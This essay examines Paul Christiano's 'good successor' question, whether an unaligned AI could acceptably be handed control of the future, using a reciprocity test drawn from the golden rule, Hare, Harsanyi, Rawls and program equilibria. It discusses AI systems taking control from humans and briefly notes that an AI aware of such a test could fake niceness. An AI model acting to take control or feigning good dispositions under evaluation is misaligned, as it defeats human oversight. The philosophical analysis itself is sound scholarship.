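# Would It Have Treated Us Well? Reciprocity as a Test for an Unaligned AI Successor

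## What a good successor is, and why reciprocity was proposed as the test

In writing on AI safety, a good successor is an AI system to which humanity could reasonably hand control of the future. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave the term this meaning in 2018. He imagined humans building AI systems that spread through the universe and achieve their goals. That future might be good because the systems are working for us, but Christiano asked whether it could also be good if they pursued aims of their own. He thought it could be with some systems, and the trait he looked for in them was a kind of reciprocity, meaning that they would have treated us well if they had been the ones in power.

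He offered this as a fallback. He still thought that building AI that does what people want was by far the most likely way to get a good outcome, and he admitted to being a bit scared of the topic because it seems to give people a license to hope for the best. But if people failed to build such AI, it would help to know which unaligned AIs would be acceptable successors and which would be disasters, and very few people had worked on the question.

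### Alignment in the narrow sense

People use "aligned" in several ways, and the puzzle only makes sense on a narrow one. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but can misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect. An assistant who buys apples because they believe H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, is still aligned because they were trying to get H what H wanted. Alignment in this sense concerns motives, so more knowledge makes an assistant better but not more aligned. An aligned AI can also make moral mistakes or even build an unaligned AI by accident.

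Christiano concedes that the definition is extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system, and we cannot infer the system's motive just from the objective its developers optimized. Evolution optimized humans for reproduction, but few humans try to have as many children as possible. "What H wants" is even harder to define. The definition also doesn't specify why the AI tries to do what H wants. An employee may do what the employer wants for the wage, without sharing any of the employer's goals.

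An AI is unaligned if it is not trying to do what its makers want, whatever it wants instead. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. But a mind that devotes itself to friendship and mathematics, relieves suffering, and takes instructions from nobody is also unaligned. Alignment doesn't guarantee that an AI is good either, since an AI aligned with a cruel operator will try to do cruel things.

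Some of Christiano's first readers objected that this made the puzzle too easy. If we would gladly give the universe to some AI, they said, we must expect it to do things we value, so it is aligned in the sense that matters, whether or not anyone designed it to be. The objection is partly right, because we can judge a successor only by our own values. But that doesn't mean the successor must share our particular ends. Someone can be glad that a neighbor loves opera while finding opera unbearable. Another reader suggested requiring a more general kind of agreement, in which the test is whether I could imagine wanting what the AI wants if only inessential facts about me were different. That seems promising, but someone still has to decide which facts are essential.

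### The gamble behind the definition

To make the term concrete, Christiano counts an AI as a good successor if you would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI.

This standard is demanding. If a future with an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so a good successor must deliver more than nine-tenths of the aligned future's value. An AI that delivered half of it would fail badly. Christiano has made the same comparison, saying that a future half as good as the one humans would make is half as bad as extinction, and that he is not excited about that.

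Giving extinction a value of zero is an assumption. If another civilization would eventually settle the galaxies that humans left empty, and do something worthwhile there, extinction has a positive value *e* and the bar rises to 0.9 + 0.1*e*. An AI indifferent to suffering might also create a great deal of it among the digital workers it built, and that future could have negative value.

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* (2023), a commentary written partly with GPT-4 about Christiano's proposal, objects that he gives little support for setting the gamble's chance of extinction at 10%. The objection is fair, but the exact number matters little as long as it is small. If the chance were 50%, the label "good successor" would cover AIs that wasted nearly half of the future's value.

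A competent aligned AI is trivially a good successor, because it will go on doing what we want after we hand over control. The hard cases are all unaligned AIs. Christiano asks mostly about what happens to other stars and galaxies, and sets aside what happens to people on Earth. An AI could therefore use those galaxies well and still be a catastrophe for the eight billion people here.

### Caring about an AI and wanting it in charge

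If an AI is conscious and can suffer, it is a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters morally for its own sake, and its makers owe it decent treatment. But the universe might still go badly if the AI got its way. Christiano therefore distinguishes being a moral patient from having preferences whose satisfaction makes the future good. Someone can believe that farmers wrong their pigs, and campaign for better barns, without wanting pigs to direct the economy. Conversely, a machine with no inner life might make the future good by filling the galaxies with flourishing creatures, simply because that was its goal.

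Christiano thinks a powerful AI's preferences matter far more for the long-run future than its own experience does, because the AI will reshape everything within its reach to fit what it wants, and its experience is a small part of the result. He also doesn't expect much good to come from preferences that happen to create happiness by accident. Suppose the AI wants to produce objects of some kind, and the objects happen to be conscious and content. The future will then contain some happiness, but far less than a deliberate effort could have achieved, because nobody will be trying to increase it.

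Some utilitarians will disagree, and may say that a universe of paperclips could be good if the AI enjoys making them enough. This position is coherent, but it requires that pleasure be more or less all that matters, and that the AI keep enjoying itself even though making paperclips doesn't obviously require enjoyment. A more serious objection is that Christiano's argument assumes agents with fairly definite goals will decide the future. If the future instead went to many messy, competing digital creatures that nobody steered, their experiences might matter more than anyone's preferences.

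Christiano still takes the welfare of machines seriously. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that the control safety researchers want over AI would be "beyond totalitarian" if applied to humans. Christiano answered that there is a significant chance we will eventually have AI systems that it would be a very big deal to mistreat, and he did not dismiss the possibility that systems of the time were already like this. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) also distinguish the danger of creating unaligned AI that threatens humanity from the danger of mistreating AI that merits moral consideration. They argue that if we create AI that merits such consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both dangers. The distinction therefore does not resolve the conflict between controlling AI and treating it well,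 but it does rule out one tempting solution, which is to treat an AI well by letting it have the universe.

People easily confuse being a moral patient with wanting good things. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)* distinguishes the two correctly, but a few lines later it uses "moral valuableness" to mean an intrinsic worth that commands respect, which is much closer to being a moral patient. Christiano worries about this confusion on a larger scale. Developers will be able to make AI systems as sympathetic as they like, and anyone who then doubted that a charming and eloquent system should inherit the world would look like a moral monster, whatever the system wanted.

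### Children and PepsiCo

Many people feel that humans should welcome AI systems as their descendants and be glad for them, however those systems choose to live. They usually grant that a paperclip maximizer would be a terrible heir, but they think it unrealistic that an AI would have such dull preferences. Christiano traces the feeling to a comparison with children. Good parents do not require their children to carry out the parents' plans, and we are glad that our own ancestors did not manage to dictate our values.

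He replies that AI systems may resemble the corporations we create, a comparison he considers just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe, doing its machine version of maximizing profit, perhaps long after profit has ceased to mean anything. That might have some intrinsic value, but it isn't obvious that it does.

Christiano says that neither the child nor the corporation is a remotely accurate analogy, and he uses PepsiCo mainly to offset the child analogy. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)* overstates his claim when it reads him as saying the corporation is the better analogy. The commentary is more useful on what each comparison omits. A child starts with human biology and grows up among humans, which supplies much of the shared understanding that makes it safe to let children go their own way. Parents also have long experience of how children turn out, and no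 child can copy itself a million times.

Comparing an unaligned AI to a corporation leaves out the possibility that the AI can be hurt, which its makers may not be entitled to ignore. Laws, the states that enforce them, and human owners and staff also restrain real companies. An automated PepsiCo in space would have none of these restraints, so if anything the comparison is too favorable to the AI.

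*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* takes a more favorable view of unaligned AI and attributes much of the pessimism about it to a stereotype. It argues that people picture the paperclip maximizer, or assume more generally that an AI's preferences will be alien or random without extraordinary efforts at alignment. Its evidence is a Twitter poll, which can suggest why people hold a belief but cannot settle whether the belief is true. The stereotype also doesn't fit the PepsiCo example, where the goal is not random but comes from ordinary commercial pressure to do useful work, the same pressure under which companies build AI.

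Christiano often met alignment researchers who held the opposite view, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. The usual argument is that human values are complicated and fragile. Losing a few parts of them may make the result worthless to us, so a mind that nobody tried to give those values will almost certainly lack them. This is plausible for a mind picked at random, but a single counterexample would refute the claim that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. Christiano's candidate is a simulated civilization that evolved much as ours did, on a planet like ours, and that differs from us only by chance. Its members would not be trying to do what we want, but anyone who says the universe would be wasted on them has to explain what was so special about the way we happened to turn out.

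I could reply that my values are mine, and that I need not be impartial between them and the values I might have had. The example will therefore persuade only people who feel some pull toward impartiality. We can also conclude very little from it about the AI systems anyone is likely to build, most of which will fall somewhere between the evolved civilization and PepsiCo. Christiano guessed that good successors might recover a quarter of the value lost by failing at alignment, but he was very uncertain and said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

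### The reversal condition

We need a way to tell good successors from bad ones, and the obvious tests don't work well. Checking whether the AI's aims match ours brings back the alignment problem, which we are assuming we could not solve. Whether the AI is conscious is a separate question from whether it would be a good successor.

Christiano starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people who can offer him nothing, largely because he would want their help if the situations were reversed, and he has similar but less certain intuitions about aliens. An unaligned AI may be much like an alien species to us. We hold all the power, but only because we got here first. We could use that power to shut out every mind unlike our own, but this might carry a significant risk of extinction, or of ending up with an AI that nobody is happy with. A "good cosmic citizen", he suggests, might prefer to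 hand over control. But if the generous hand over control to anyone, the universe gradually passes from the generous to the selfish. He therefore requires the successor to be "nice", meaning that in our place it would itself have given control to an alien mind rather than risk extinction.

An unaligned AI meets the reversal condition if it would have treated us well had our positions been reversed. Imagine that the AI had come first and had to choose between letting us inherit the world and keeping the world for itself at a serious risk of losing everything. The AI passes if it would have let us inherit. An automated PepsiCo presumably would have shut us out, so it would fail. An AI can pass without liking what we like or being able to suffer.

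Both "our position" and "treated us well" need defining. Since we made the AI and not the reverse, it is unclear how much of our situation it should have in the imagined case. It should certainly have our power, but should it also share our ignorance about what the other side would do? Treating us well might mean being willing to help anyone, or only those who would have helped it. Reciprocity may also be the wrong thing to test. An AI could deal fairly with every other civilization and still want only paperclips for its own share, and it is hard to see how fairness alone would make such a future nine-tenths as valuable as the aligned one. The AI might behave well in the imagined case but not in the real one, where it would hold all the power and humans would have nothing left to offer it. In practice, it is unclear whether any method of building AI produces this disposition, and whether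 an examiner could tell it from an imitation, since a system aware of the test would have every reason to look nice. Even a clear pass would not settle when to act on it. Christiano would still rather build an aligned AI, because that keeps the choice open.

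## Role-reversal tests in ethics and what they say about an AI

Philosophers have long asked people to judge an act by imagining themselves on the receiving end of it. Some tests ask them to imagine only being in the other person's circumstances, including how much power that person has, while others ask them to imagine having the other person's preferences as well. The difference is often small between two people, because most people want similar things, but it matters a great deal when one side is an AI that wants only paperclips.

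### The golden rule

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* gives the familiar wording, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you", and a "silver rule" that only forbids doing to others what you would not want done to you. When I apply the golden rule literally, I imagine being in my neighbor's position but keep my own preferences, so if I enjoy loud music at midnight, I may play it for him. *Golden Rule Reasoning, Moral Judgment, and Law* defends the rule mainly by trying to free it from this kind of projection.

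Immanuel Kant dismissed the negative version of the Golden Rule in a footnote. He complained that it contains no duties to oneself and no duty of benevolence, since many people would gladly go without help if that excused them from helping others. He added that a criminal could use it to argue that the judge should not send him to prison, because she would not want to go there herself.

The complaint about benevolence also applies to AI. A self-sufficient machine that never expected to need anything could accept a world in which nobody helps anybody. It would satisfy the silver rule but fail the reversal condition, which requires that it would have helped us.

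The standard reply to the complaint about the criminal is that the rule calls for due consideration of any relevant difference between persons. Taylor's *The Golden Rule* quotes a text that makes this point and also raises the problem of the overly lenient judge. The judge can point out that the man in the dock robbed someone and she did not. She can also imagine being his next victim. But someone still has to decide which differences are relevant, and the robber and the judge may disagree.

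The philosopher Harry Gensler, who wrote a book defending the golden rule, words it more carefully: treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation. This forbids a combination rather than directly prescribing any act. *Gensler's Golden Rule*, by the forum user jorndoe (2022), describes the forbidden combination as doing something to another person while being unwilling that it be done to me if I were in the same situation. Kant's judge can still sentence criminals under this wording, because she can be willing now that a court should sentence her if she ever robs a bank, even though she would beg for mercy when the day came.

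An account on the website GCGI explains that, for Gensler, "the same situation" includes the other person's likes and dislikes. It gives the example of asking white Americans to imagine being black and being told that they could not vote or eat at most restaurants. So I imagine having the other person's preferences as well as their position, but I judge that case by what I am willing to accept today. This makes a large difference for an AI, because I can sincerely be willing for somebody to keep me away from the world's factories if I ever came to want only paperclips.

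A paperclip maximizer can be just as consistent. It can be willing that a machine should clear it out of the way if it were a human standing on useful iron. Gensler's rule forbids making exceptions for oneself, and neither side here makes one.

### Hare's creditor

R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, tried to derive a stronger result from the meaning of the word "ought". He held that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that whoever makes one must judge every relevantly similar case the same way. He also held that they are prescriptive, meaning that accepting one commits a person to wanting it carried out.

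Hare's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* relates it, involves three people. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B simply decides to imprison A, Hare's argument doesn't apply to him. But if B says that he *ought* to imprison A, he accepts a principle under which creditors should imprison debtors who don't pay. The principle applies to C and B too, so B must also be able to say "Let C put me into prison." He presumably can't, so he must give up the claim that he ought to imprison A. The argument would hold even if B owed nobody anything and had no reason to fear C, because he would still have to accept prison in the hypothetical case where he is the debtor.

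B might say that his case is different. *Hare on Universalizability* by Lemasters explains Hare's answer that B may cite only properties he would still count as relevant if someone else had them. Under this rule, someone who says that humans should keep the universe because they are made of flesh must accept that, if he were made of silicon and flesh-based creatures were in charge, they should shut him out.

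Hare insisted on asking what B says now about a case in which he is the debtor, rather than what B *would* say if he were the debtor, since B could dismiss that opinion as merely hypothetical. As with Gensler, the answer then depends on B's present preferences. B might be a "fanatic" who cares so much about punishing debtors that he sincerely accepts prison for himself. In 1963 Hare admitted that his argument could not persuade such a person.

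A human fanatic gives up other things he wants, such as staying out of prison, for his ideal. A paperclip maximizer is a purer fanatic than any human because it wants only paperclips and so has nothing to give up.

Hare later tried to close this gap by revising his account of what it means to imagine being someone. On this account, if I suppose that I am Napoleon, I must weigh his preferences as if they were mine. Because I am prescribing for every role at once, I have to weigh everyone's preferences equally, according to how strong they are and how many people have them. Moral ideals count as just one more preference. This test fully swaps preferences, and it turns Hare's theory into a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences.

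The fanatic no longer escapes the test, but the maximizer's desire for paperclips now counts, and it counts heavily if it is intense or if the AI has made a billion copies of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hare did not finish working out which preferences to include. He might have counted only preferences about one's own experiences and excluded "external" ones, which are about things that may never enter one's consciousness. The maximizer's main preference is external, since it is about how much metal is made into paperclips. Excluding it would remove most of the AI's claim, but the test would then depend on what the AI feels, which is a question about whether it is a moral patient.

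Hare's argument also applies only to those who make moral judgments, and he accepted that anyone can avoid morality's constraints by declining to make them. A machine that calculates how to get more paperclips but makes no judgments about what it ought to do breaks none of his rules. This is why the reversal condition concerns what an AI would have done rather than whether it could be argued into doing it.

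Alasdair MacIntyre made a different objection, which Lemasters also discusses. He thought Hare had mistaken one kind of morality, the liberal kind in which everyone is judged by the same standard, for morality itself. His example was Captain Oates, who walked into the snow to his death. MacIntyre denied that it makes sense to say Oates did what he ought to have done, because such heroism goes beyond duty. Handing the world to strangers might be heroic in the same way. If so, an AI that would have kept the world could still be decent, and the reversal condition would reject a successor we had little reason to fear.

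### Two veils of ignorance

The economist John Harsanyi turned role reversal into a choice under risk. As Heath (1988) describes it, an observer chooses between social arrangements, knowing they have an equal chance of taking any member's place in society. The observer must also judge each place by the feelings and attitudes of the person who occupies it. This swaps preferences as well as position, and Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, describes personal identity itself as being at risk.

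If there are *n* people and person *i* gets utility *uᵢ* from an arrangement, the observer values the arrangement at

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₙ*) / *n*,

which is simply the average. As *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out, Harsanyi thought that this equal weighting followed from rational choice without any further ethical assumption.

Suppose the only parties are humanity and a paperclip maximizer, and each rates getting the whole universe at 1 and getting none of it at 0. Humans might be nearly satisfied with half the universe and rate it at 0.9. The maximizer values every paperclip equally, so it rates half at 0.5. Giving everything to either side has an average value of (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, while an equal split has an average value of (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7. Harsanyi's observer would therefore give the maximizer a large share, but not everything.

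These numbers depend on choices that are hard to defend. The AI's preferences hardly matter if we count it once and eight billion humans separately, but ours hardly matter if we count each of its copies. It is also unclear why both scales should run from 0 to 1. We can compare a headache with a broken leg across people because we are built alike, but we have no similar basis for deciding how many paperclips are worth one human life to the observer. An AI that nobody has built yet is not a member of any society, so the observer needs another reason to include it when the decision is whether to build it.

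John Rawls used a veil of ignorance for a different purpose. His parties choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. Rawls wrote that the veil will "nullify the effects of specific contingencies which put men at odds" (quoted in Gray's lecture slides, *Harsanyi and Rawls*). Unlike Harsanyi's observer, the parties don't take on each person's preferences in turn. They don't know their own aims in life either, so they try to secure things useful for almost any aim, such as liberty and income. Rawls also gave them no probabilities, and argued that they would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule called maximin.

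Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied to Rawls that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that the parties should maximize expected utility. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks people misdescribe their disagreement as a technical quarrel about decision theory. He reads Harsanyi's model as expressing an ideal of impersonality, and Rawls's as expressing autonomy, impartiality and reciprocity.

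Moehler's reading matters for AI because reciprocity adds a requirement to the veil. A paperclip maximizer would do well as one of Rawls's parties at first. Resources are useful for making paperclips, and if it didn't know its goal, it would want a fair share of them. But Rawls also expects the parties to keep to the principles once the veil is lifted and they know how strong they are. A maximizer with all the power would have no reason to keep to them.

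### The two readings applied to paperclips

Suppose engineers have built a paperclip maximizer and can still switch it off, and it asks them to hand over the world. If one of them puts herself in its position but keeps her own preferences, she imagines being trapped in a machine and missing her friends. She would want somebody to let her out, and she can conclude that people should release a human mind trapped in a machine. But the maximizer doesn't share her preferences. Her thought experiment supports only successors who want roughly what she wants, which leaves out the unaligned successors that people worry about.

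If she takes on its preferences too, she wants the universe full of paperclips and would be grateful to anyone who let her fill it. But she would reach the same result for an AI that wanted postage stamps, or one that wanted as much suffering as possible, because anyone who fully adopts a goal will want it achieved.

Harsanyi and the later Hare can partly answer this, because they count everyone the act affects. If an AI wanted suffering, its victims' preferences would count against it. But an AI that filled an empty galaxy with paperclips would have no victims, so its desire for paperclips would count for as much as an equally strong desire to fill the galaxy with music and conversation. One can hold this view, but then the only way to tell good successors from bad ones is by how strongly they want things.

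The reversal condition avoids the dilemma because it tests how the AI would treat us if it had our power and kept its own preferences. The golden rule instead concerns what I would want if I were in the AI's position. A paperclip maximizer with our power would have kept the world for paperclips, so it fails the reversal condition, and we never need to decide how much its desires are worth.

The golden rule therefore does not by itself supply the reversal condition. If I would want help in someone's place, that is a reason to help them even if they would have walked past me. Christiano adds the requirement that they would have helped me to protect the generous from the selfish, which is not the reason behind the golden rule. It is somewhat unclear whether he means the rule as a statement of what he values or as a policy. He has called it an intuition that comes before that distinction.

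### Swapping only the inessential facts

The test that one of Christiano's readers suggested, in which only inessential facts about me change, falls between these two readings. People do something like this all the time. Understanding Humanism's *What's wrong with the Golden Rule* gives an example using crisps, in which I assume that my guest shares my general wants but not my specific tastes. I should not give him my favorite flavor if he hates it, but I can reason that he would like something he enjoys, because I would.

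The method works well for an alien that composes with smells instead of sounds. If I had its nose, I might well love what it loves, and having a different nose doesn't seem to change anything important about me. The method gives a less clear answer for a paperclip-making AI, because I can describe the AI as wanting paperclips, wanting to make things, or wanting to carry out its plans. If I say it wants paperclips, we have nothing in common. If I say it wants to carry out its plans, it passes the test, but so does every other agent, because we all want that.

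Hare's critics found the same weakness in universalizability. Don Locke argued that it reduces to the trivial claim that cases are alike unless they are different. The result depends on which differences count, and the test does not settle that. Hare's rule helps a little, since I may not call a fact essential when it favors me and inessential when it favors someone else. That rules out "being human" as an essential fact for anyone who would resent being excluded by aliens for not being an alien, but not for someone who would accept the exclusion.

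The reader who proposed the test saw that the set of essential facts could be as small as whether the agent would take part in a fair exchange with other civilizations, or large enough to include a whole list of virtues. The first option is the same as the reversal condition. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* shows how easily a list of virtues becomes parochial. When asked for a general definition of niceness, a language model listed kindness, patience, good listening and humility, among others. The commentary rightly warns that these views depend on our being biological creatures who know we will die, can do little alone and evolved to feel empathy. A mind could lack patience because it never has to wait, and it is hard to see why that should count against it.

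### An AI from the same distribution

Christiano suggests a way to decide which facts are inessential, though he doesn't put it in those terms. He would find the golden-rule argument "extremely compelling" if the AI came from exactly the same distribution over possible civilizations as humans do. Suppose the same process produced both our civilization and the AI's, with chance settling the details of each. The differences between us would then be accidents, and any argument we could make in our own favor before knowing how those accidents turned out would apply equally to the AI.

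Suppose chance decides which of two such civilizations comes first and has the power. The first can keep control and accept a 10% chance of extinction, or it can safely hand control to the second. Suppose also that each cares only about its own use of the universe, which it values at 1. If the first always keeps control, a civilization that doesn't know whether it will come first expects ½ × 0.9 = 0.45. If the first always hands over control, that civilization expects ½ × 1 = 0.5, because it comes second half the time and then receives everything. Both therefore expect more if the first always hands over control, even though neither cares about the other.

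This is Harsanyi's veil of ignorance with two possible positions, and it avoids his problem of comparing utilities because each civilization compares only its own prospects. But the calculation assumes that both would follow the same policy. If we hand over control and they would not have, our expected outcome is worse than if we had kept it. The result also depends on whether we should reason as if we did not know who came first, when we do know.

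The argument depends mostly on the assumption of an identical distribution, and Christiano says that in reality there are almost certainly differences. Some might be small. For example, the planets in a simulation might be 10% smaller than real planets, or its designers might choose some of the random events to favor life, or let a smaller population evolve over more generations. He has what he calls a weak intuition that none of this should make a big moral difference. I find that plausible for the size of planets, but I'm less sure about smaller populations and favorable events. These might change how much the creatures had to compete or depend on one another, which could affect their attitude to strangers.

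Role reversal is a much more remote possibility for an AI that a company trains to do useful work. Its designers chose its goals or shaped them by training, and chance could never have made humans the product and the AI the company. The argument that chance could have reversed the roles therefore gives no reason to think that such an AI would use the universe as well as we would. Any reason to think so would have to come from evidence about the AI itself.

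### Humans in the AI's place

Most of these examples put humans in charge and ask them to imagine being the AI. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, puts humans in the AI's place from the start. Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their own interests, and he writes seven short memoirs by such humans. He is exploring how hard it would be to instruct an AI that is to us as we are to ants. He takes alignment as the goal and says he argues neither for nor against giving the AI its freedom. The memoirs are still useful for testing role reversal, though he didn't write them for that.

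In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, feeling deep satisfaction when one dies. They never develop a theory of disease, and when the ants start dying in large numbers, they carry on with their tasks, not especially troubled. In the sixth, humans have filled other planets with laboratories and are expanding through the galaxy, all to keep the ants on Earth safe.

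A human reader will probably feel that these lives are a terrible waste, as Conitzer expects. Readers react this way because they imagine themselves in that position while still wanting science and freedom. The people in the memoirs don't want those things, or don't mind lacking them, so their lives look fine if we take on their preferences as well. The memoirs therefore give us very little reason to free an aligned AI that is content, though we might still object to making creatures content with so little. Conitzer also warns that our special consideration for other humans may mislead us about the sixth memoir, because the humans in it stand in for AI.

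In the seventh memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences attempts the full swap across a very large gap by trying to work out what ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that could comprehend such possibilities would have to be a different creature. Philosophy Now's *The Not So Golden Rule* makes a related objection to Gensler's rule, which, like the literal version, requires people to imagine themselves in another's place. That is difficult between humans and may be impossible between an ant and a physicist.

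The same problem affects the reversal condition. Giving an ant our position means giving it our power, and much of our power comes from our intelligence. But an ant with human intelligence would no longer have an ant's preferences, or at least we have no idea what it would want. Creditors and debtors have much the same abilities, so we can imagine them trading positions while keeping their preferences. If an AI is far more intelligent than we are, imagining it with our power and us with its dependence means changing both minds, and we may learn little about the real AI from what the changed one would do.

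We can also consider how humans, who were never aligned to ants, have treated them. We pave over their nests and poison the ones that get into the kitchen. If ants could apply the reversal condition to us, they would judge us badly, even though we are often kind to each other. Ants may be too simple to have a serious claim on us, but a superintelligent AI could say the same about humans, and by Hare's rule we would have to accept that reason if we use it ourselves.

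### Whether moral standing depends on reciprocity

Some philosophers have gone further than the reversal condition, which is about who should have power, and based moral standing on the ability to reciprocate. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) treats morality as constraints that rational people accept because everyone does better when everyone accepts them. Someone who can offer nothing in return has no place in such a bargain. Gauthier accepted that this morality excludes animals and some humans with severe disabilities.

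Rawls held a milder view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought we owe equal justice to beings who can have a conception of their own good and a sense of justice, meaning a settled desire to act on fair principles. He considered these capacities sufficient but did not claim they were necessary. He also thought cruelty to animals was wrong, though he placed the duty to avoid it outside his theory of justice.

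The obvious objection is that newborn babies and cows can't reciprocate, yet it is wrong to torture them. Defenders of reciprocity can reply that the baby will later be able to reciprocate, and Rawls does count a capacity that has not yet developed. But this reply doesn't cover the cow, or a child who will never develop the capacity. It also has an odd consequence for AI. Developers could perhaps train almost any system to reciprocate, which would seem to give the untrained system a claim to justice, and it is unclear why it should have one.

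Another reply is that parents care about their babies, so anyone who wants to cooperate with the parents must leave the babies alone. But this gives no protection to an orphan whom nobody loves. A defender could instead propose trustees to bargain for those who cannot bargain for themselves. This gives the right answer about the orphan, but only because the trustee speaks for the orphan's interests, so the orphan's protection rests on those interests rather than on reciprocity.

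The most defensible reply is to narrow the claim. Reciprocity may explain what people who cooperate owe each other, such as a fair share of what they produce together, while other duties arise because a being can suffer. Christiano's position fits this narrower claim, since he wants to relieve suffering in factory farms and requires reciprocity only from a candidate for control of the universe. We can require it there and still hold that babies have a strong claim to care, though not to power. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)* misses this distinction when it says that applying the golden rule becomes problematic with an AI that cannot reciprocate. The AI's inability to reciprocate is a good reason not to give it power, but does not justify hurting it.

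Gauthier's stronger claim would also have strange implications for AI systems. A machine with no inner life could have full moral standing if it kept its bargains, even though a machine that suffered but had nothing to offer would have none. And if an AI became so powerful that it gained nothing from cooperating with humans, we would be in the position Gauthier assigned to animals, with no moral standing.

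## What exactly the AI must be disposed to do

Requiring reciprocity from a candidate for power does not specify what the candidate must be disposed to do. People easily confuse four conditions here, and an AI can meet one while failing another.

### Four conditions

Under the golden rule, we should be generous to the AI whatever it is like, so generosity cannot distinguish good successors from bad ones. The reversal condition depends on what the AI would have done in our place. Repayment is a prediction that the AI will treat us well once it has control, whatever its motive. Christiano needs a narrower condition than any of these, which we can call selective reversal. The AI would have ceded control to us, and it would have refused to cede it to any agent that does not itself pass this test.

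Suppose engineers build a paperclip maximizer with a fixed rule that it must leave the Earth alone. It will repay us modestly, but it fails the reversal condition because it would have shut us out if it had come first. A civilization that would gladly have given us everything meets the condition, even if it takes the universe we gave it and repays nothing.

Repayment is also hard to secure through incentives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes David Hume on two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other harvest. But the farmer who is helped first has no selfish reason to return the help, so his neighbor, foreseeing this, doesn't help him, and both lose their crops. Humans who hand over control are like the farmer who has to help first, and they will have no later chance to punish an AI that doesn't repay them. They have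 to rely on the AI's dispositions, which the reversal tests are meant to reveal.

Under selective reversal, humans must also meet a condition. An AI with the disposition Christiano wants would have examined us before letting us inherit, and it would have refused if we were the kind of civilization that keeps everything for itself. If humans are selfish, then the AI's failure to treat us well in the imagined case is our fault, not the AI's.

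### Why an AI that would cede control to anyone is a poor heir

An unconditional cooperator meets the reversal condition because it would have handed control to anybody, including us. One of Christiano's readers pointed out that our successor may later have to make the same choice about an AI of its own, and that if it cedes control to whatever it has built, we have in effect given the universe to a random civilization.

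The equivalence is exact only if the successor always hands over. Suppose it has a probability *a* of building an AI aligned with itself, in which case it keeps the universe and uses it as well as we could wish. Otherwise it cedes control to a random civilization, which we can assume would achieve a fifth of the value of our own aligned future. The expected value is

*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*).

At *a* = 0.5 this comes to 0.6, far below the 0.9 that Christiano's definition requires. To be a good successor, the unconditional cooperator would need at least an 87.5% chance of solving its own alignment problem.

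Rewarding unconditional cooperators also gives nobody a reason to be considerate, since they help a civilization that shuts everyone else out as much as they help a generous one.

### Two consistent answers

Selective reversal is circular, because whether an AI passes depends on how it would treat agents that pass. The condition must also require a willingness to cede control to us, because an AI that would never cede control to anyone trivially satisfies "cedes control only to agents that pass".

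Consider two civilizations, A and B, either of which might come first. Each would cede control to the other if the other passes, and would refuse otherwise. A passes if it would cede control to B, and B passes if it would cede control to A. There are four possible verdicts:

- If both pass, each would cede control to the other, so both do pass.
- If neither passes, each would refuse the other, so neither does pass.
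- If only A passes, then B would cede control to A, so B passes after all, which is a contradiction.
- If only B passes, the same contradiction arises with the names exchanged.

The first two verdicts are each consistent, and the definition doesn't determine which one applies. The difference matters to both civilizations because, under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, each expects 0.5 if both pass and 0.45 if neither does.

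The same trouble arises in any game where one player's strategy refers to the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two players who each imitate the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their strategies. If one player imitates and the other does the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both strategies. To get a definite answer, we have to know how each agent reaches its decision, as well as the rule it is trying to follow.

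### Programs that read each other

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model for this. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) uses a version in which both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. In succession, cooperating corresponds to being willing to cede control, though the match is loose because only one side ever actually has control to cede.

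In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which the players submit computer programs, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) describes the program that Tennenholtz proposed, which cooperates if the opponent is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1.

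This breaks the circle because a program can compare two texts without first working out what either one will do. But it makes cooperation fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't affect how it runs, makes the programs defect against each other. A civilization that used this rule would cede control only to duplicates of itself, and no unaligned AI would qualify.

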